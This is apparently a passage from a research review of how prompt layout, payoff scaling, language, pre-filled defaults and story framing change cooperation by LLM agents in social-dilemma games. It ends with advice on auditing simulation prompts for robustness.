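| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

For the bullet list, interaction amplified the effect in three models and reduced it in DeepSeek. DeepSeek's pairs probably cooperated almost all the time with either persona. The list led to a net eight more defections in 600 decisions, and the agents' earnings fell by the amount expected from eight isolated defections against a cooperating partner. When agents never provoke each other, their play doesn't show how they would respond to provocation, but a difference can appear when they play against a program that defects.

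The table version had the reverse effect on GPT-5.2. It changed the model's behaviour against the fixed programs by 59 points on average, so the behaviour must have changed against at least three of the four. Yet it made almost no difference to play between two copies of the model. One possible reason is that an agent can exploit partners that never respond and still cooperate with one that would. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only against fixed programs would have thought the table more disruptive than the list, even though it was the list that destroyed cooperation.

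The measure doesn't isolate interaction perfectly, because the two settings used different prompts. Agents facing a program read that their opponent followed a fixed policy they didn't know, which gives them a reason to look for weaknesses. Agents facing a copy read that the other player was a model "with the same prompt framing", which gives them a reason to expect an opponent that thinks as they do. This difference may account for part of what Ye and colleagues call amplification. A cleaner test would give agents the same description of their opponent in both settings and use only tit-for-tat as the program.

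Ye and colleagues also tested a larger population, though without a social dilemma. They simulated 100 social media users who had fixed opinions on AI regulation and could post, reply, repost or stay silent. They wrote each user's profile either as a bullet list or as prose. Across the two formats, GPT-5.2's agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of cases, but they replied to or reposted the same person in only 55.1%. With prose profiles, they engaged more often with people who disagreed with them. A developer who checked only the types of action would have found almost no difference. The two profiles weren't quite equivalent, since the list gave the user's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 and the prose put it into words.

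### Cents, dollars and thousands

People can always argue about whether two sentences mean the same thing. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number avoids most of that argument because it changes only the game's units. An agent that cares only about its payoffs should play for 3 and 5 points exactly as it plays for 300 and 500.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 10,000 games between copies of the same model. Each game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma framed as a criminal interrogation. A player receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect, 0 for defecting alone and 10 for cooperating alone. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by each of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. Each agent also read a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last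 two columns below show cooperation under the cooperative persona minus cooperation under the selfish one, in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across the ten scales | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
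| Qwen3-235B | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

All five models behaved differently depending on the scale of the penalties, and chance is very unlikely to explain any of these differences. Most of the large changes happened between the smallest penalties and ordinary whole numbers. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales.

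An agent could reasonably respond to the scale if it cares about something besides its penalties, such as being cooperative. If it places a fixed value on cooperation, that value would outweigh small penalties but hardly matter against large ones, so cooperation should fall as the stakes rise. Qwen's cooperation did fall slightly, but GPT's and Grok's rose, so a fixed value on cooperation can't explain the largest effects. Han and colleagues suggest, among other things, that models may process small decimals differently because they are rare in training text. Their experiment can't be used to distinguish between the explanations, but they propose a version that ranks the outcomes in words, which would show whether the numbers themselves matter.

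*Corrupted by Reasoning* provides weaker evidence. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens, chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without that option, and then decided how much to contribute. The researchers also tried 10 and 40 tokens, in one run each. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.0 tokens out of 10, 5.4 out of 20 and 6.1 out of 40. Its contribution fell from half of its tokens to 15%, but the model may have been giving about five tokens whatever the budget. The comparison is also imperfect because the number of tokens for rewards and punishments didn't change with the budget.

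Units also matter when users copy one another, because they set how strongly users respond to success unless researchers put earnings on a fixed scale, as Willis and colleagues do. In their imitation formula, multiplying all earnings by ten would have the same effect as multiplying β by ten, even if no agent changed its play.

### When "selfish" agents cooperate more

The persona results are more worrying for a designer than the scale effect. At the two smallest scales, every model cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale, but Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative persona at larger scales, so the same instruction had opposite effects depending on the scale.

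The interrogation story may be partly responsible. A suspect who "cooperates" in an ordinary crime story is helping the police, which in this game means betraying the other suspect. The actions were called Option A and Option B, so their names wouldn't correct that reading. This could explain Qwen's and Grok's behavior, but not why Claude and Gemini switched direction when the numbers grew. Testing the same two personas in an abstract version of the game would help settle the question.

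These games also suggest that the toy case exaggerates how fast defection spreads. All five models had a stronger tendency to repeat their own last move than to copy their partner's, and Qwen was slightly more likely to cooperate after its partner defected. Agents like these react less to a single slip than agents that never forgive. They may also stay closer to their opening move, which would make a prompt's effect on that move more important.

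### Translations that aren't quite translations

Han and colleagues ran every condition in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Within each model, the effect of payoff scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Four of the five models were most sensitive to payoff scale in English. No single language produced the most cooperation in all five models.

Such differences can't safely be attributed to culture, because two of the prompts contain an error. The Chinese and Arabic versions list the outcomes as penalties and then tell the agent to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues kept the error because they wanted prompts identical to those in an earlier study. An agent that took the instruction literally would always choose the cooperative option, which gives 10 instead of 6 if the other player defects and 2 instead of 0 if the other cooperates. The researchers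 would record this choice as cooperation. Comparisons between payoff scales in the same language are still valid because any error is the same at every scale, but comparisons between languages are not reliable evidence about the effect of language.

Translating the prompt doesn't always change the outcome. Curvo and colleagues' fishery lasted about as long with Japanese instructions as with English ones. For most models, that game ends in either collapse or survival, so a small change in behaviour could easily go unnoticed.

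Language could have a larger effect if agents inherit text from one another. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at ICML in 2026, studied this with 50 GPT-4o agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma on various networks. Their strategies were written as prompts in English, French or Hindi, and these prompts spread and changed over 100 generations. Cooperation survived in all three languages, but English populations kept a balanced mix of strategies, French populations fluctuated the most, and Hindi populations drifted towards defection.

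The Hindi drift may come from the way the model rewrites strategies, and so may the rise in Claude's generosity in the donor game. A loss of 0.2 percentage points per generation would add up to 20 points over 100 generations, but detecting it in a single generation would take an enormous number of runs. The network also mattered. Networks with a few highly connected agents sustained the most cooperation, while populations where everyone was connected to everyone else swung between extremes. There, we can learn little about either of two languages from a difference between them at any one moment.

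### A number already filled in

Montero-Porras and colleagues, who found that models' choices moved towards a pre-filled number, compared four versions of the short sentence that followed the number. They used two four-player games. In one, each player takes up to 30 tokens from the shared resource. In the other, each player contributes up to 30 tokens, and the players lose their contributions if the total is below 60.

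Pull is the probability of choosing a number when it is pre-filled minus the probability of choosing it when no number is filled in. The table gives averages over the seven models and all the values tested, in percentage points.

| Wording after the pre-filled number | Shared resource | Shared fund |
|---|---|---|
| "you can change it if you want" | 53 | 41 |
| "you may keep it or choose another" | 70 | 43 |
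| "select whatever number you prefer" | 42 | 15 |
| "The system suggests" the number; choose your own | 70 | 32 |

All four versions leave the agent free to choose. Yet Llama 3.3 70B chose a pre-filled 18 with 99% probability under the first wording and 0% under the third. GPT-5.4 chose a pre-filled 26 with 27% probability under the first wording and 88% under the second.

These differences can decide what happens to a group. If four players each take 26 tokens, they take 104 in total, and the resource is worthless above 92. Qwen3.5 9B followed the pre-filled 26 with 90% probability under the second wording and 0% under the third. Four independent copies would therefore all choose 26 about two thirds of the time under the second wording and never under the third.

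The third wording also weakened the pull of 11 tokens, which is close to the best choice for the group, so it is not a general safeguard. A designer can't use it to make agents ignore a harmful default while still following a sensible one.

The experiment measured only a first reaction. The models had to answer with only a number, and the researchers switched off reasoning in the GPT models. Models that can think before answering might follow defaults less, or find reasons to follow them. The agents also made only one decision, so the results don't show whether the defaults would still influence them after they saw the effect on the resource.

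### The same payoffs in a different story

In further runs, Ye and colleagues kept the paragraph persona and changed how the prompt described the game. A moral version described defection as a choice to "Exploit the other person for personal gain". With this version, GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 points more than with the standard description. The other three models changed by less than 10 points, and of those three changes, only DeepSeek's 2-point increase was statistically significant.

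Another version described cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as riskier. This is arguably wrong, since the worst result is 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. A new story can easily add information like this that the original prompt did not contain. The effects were still small, at most about 8 points in either direction compared with the standard description.

The results also suggest a rewording effect that Ye and colleagues don't discuss. If the moral version raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, cooperation under the standard description was at most 80.7%. But the same model with the same persona cooperated 98.2% of the time in the layout experiment. The published prompts for the two experiments describe the game in different words, and only the layout prompt says that the other player is a model with the same framing. These differences probably explain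 the gap of at least 17 points.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their public goods game as a community project and concluded that the story did not significantly alter the core behaviours. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 93.5% of its tokens with the original prompt and 94.0% with the story. It had little room to contribute more, so the test could only have revealed a fall. o1-mini free-rode, contributing a quarter of its tokens or less, in 69% of its decisions with the original prompt and 46% with the story. The researchers still describe o1-mini as mostly defecting, which is fair compared with Llama, but the drop in free-riding is too large to dismiss as no effect.

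The drop is hard to interpret because the story version was run only once. Besides changing the setting, the story told agents that their success depended on how well the group collaborated, and asked them to consider what was best for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success". The researchers had deliberately kept hints about goals out of the original prompt. So o1-mini may have responded to a partly new goal, or the run may just have been unusual.

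Earlier experiments found that changing the story had larger effects. Most models that ruined the fishery in Curvo and colleagues' study kept a shared house clean, even though the two games were mathematically the same. In the study by Hsing and colleagues, cooperation lasted better when the game was framed as a pandemic than when it was abstract. A developer can reasonably want an agent to behave differently in a hospital and in a bidding war, so a strong response to the story is a defect only if the developer intended the agent to follow the payoffs alone.

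### A null result from 41 models

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) provides the best evidence that wording doesn't matter. The researchers had 41 open-weight models play six games, including a shared resource game and a public goods game, with a standard prompt and an alternative. They scored each simulation from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the outcome if every player is selfish. The choice of prompt changed the score by 0.007, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.014. With almost 26,000 simulations, they would probably have detected a large average effect.

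This result is more impressive the more the prompts differed. Kumar and colleagues describe the difference as "Now make your decision" against "Please make your decision now", which few people would expect to matter. But the alternative prompt they print for the public goods game is a fuller paraphrase that calls the game a group investment activity and explains each option in new sentences, which makes the result somewhat stronger.

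The main weakness of Kumar and colleagues' result is that it averages across models. If a paraphrase raises the score by 0.2 for half of the models and lowers it by 0.2 for the rest, the average effect is zero. Han and colleagues found something similar when they changed the payoff scale. The average over their five models varied by 15 points, less than the individual figures for Grok, GPT and Gemini, because the models moved in different directions. Kumar and colleagues' result shows that the alternative prompt doesn't make models more or less cooperative on average, but not that rewording the prompt would leave any particular model's cooperation unchanged.

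Telling models to think about what the other players were thinking moved scores 0.035 towards the group's best outcome, about five times the effect of the paraphrase. Asking them to reason step by step made no difference. This fits the idea that prompts matter more when they change what an agent considers than when they only change the wording. But the bullet list in Ye and colleagues' study is a serious exception that nobody has yet explained.

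### How to audit a prompt

How much testing a prompt needs depends on what someone wants to conclude from the simulation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses. Someone exploring an idea should at least check that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, one random seed or one model. Someone claiming to know why cooperation arises has to vary the agents' descriptions, memory and rules of interaction as well. Someone using a simulation to choose a policy has to test the most, because other people may take its output as a forecast.

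Their later paper turns this into a procedure. Before running anything, researchers write down the claim, the changes they will try and how much the result may vary before the claim fails. They also decide which changes are relevant to the question. If cooperation depends on a relevant feature, such as the story, the claim holds only for some stories. If it depends on an irrelevant one, such as whether the persona is a paragraph or a list, the claim is about the implementation. The claim that GPT-5.2's agents cooperate stably in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fails this standard.

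Testing only two or three paraphrases can easily miss a wording that destroys cooperation. Suppose one in ten reasonable paraphrases would do so. A developer who tries five has a 59% chance of missing the problem, and would need to try 22 to have a 90% chance of finding it. With a fixed budget, running many paraphrases a few times each is therefore usually better than running one paraphrase hundreds of times. A second person should check that the paraphrases ask for the same thing. This check would have caught the error in the Chinese and Arabic prompts.

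The number of runs needed depends on how much the outcomes vary. Kumar and colleagues found that about 20 simulations gave a stable estimate of a model's average behaviour in their games, but 20 is not enough when pairs tend to end up either cooperating or defecting. With a standard deviation of 35 points, as in the bullet-list comparison, 30 runs give a margin of error of about 13 points, and reducing it to 5 takes around 190 runs. Researchers should also plot individual runs, since an average of 23% can come from a population that rarely cooperates or from one that cooperates fully in some runs.

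The agents in the audit should interact with each other, in groups as large as those planned for deployment. Tests against fixed programs gave misleading results for both the list and the table with GPT-5.2, and tests in pairs may miss a problem that appears in larger groups. In the toy case, if each agent defects by mistake 0.1% of the time, a pair gets through ten rounds without a defection 98% of the time. A group of 64, where a single defection ends cooperation, gets through them 53% of the time.

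Researchers should audit each model and report its results separately, because the bullet list led to a 78-point drop for Claude but only a 1-point drop for DeepSeek. They should also count unreadable answers. Ye and colleagues record a defection if an agent's answer is still unreadable after two attempts, and Han and colleagues do so after three. A layout that leads a model to format its answers badly would then appear to make it selfish. Han and colleagues guard against this by allowing at most 2% of the decisions in a batch to be recorded this way.

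An audit covers only the texts and model versions included in it, so a developer who later turns a paragraph of the system prompt into a list has to test the prompt again.
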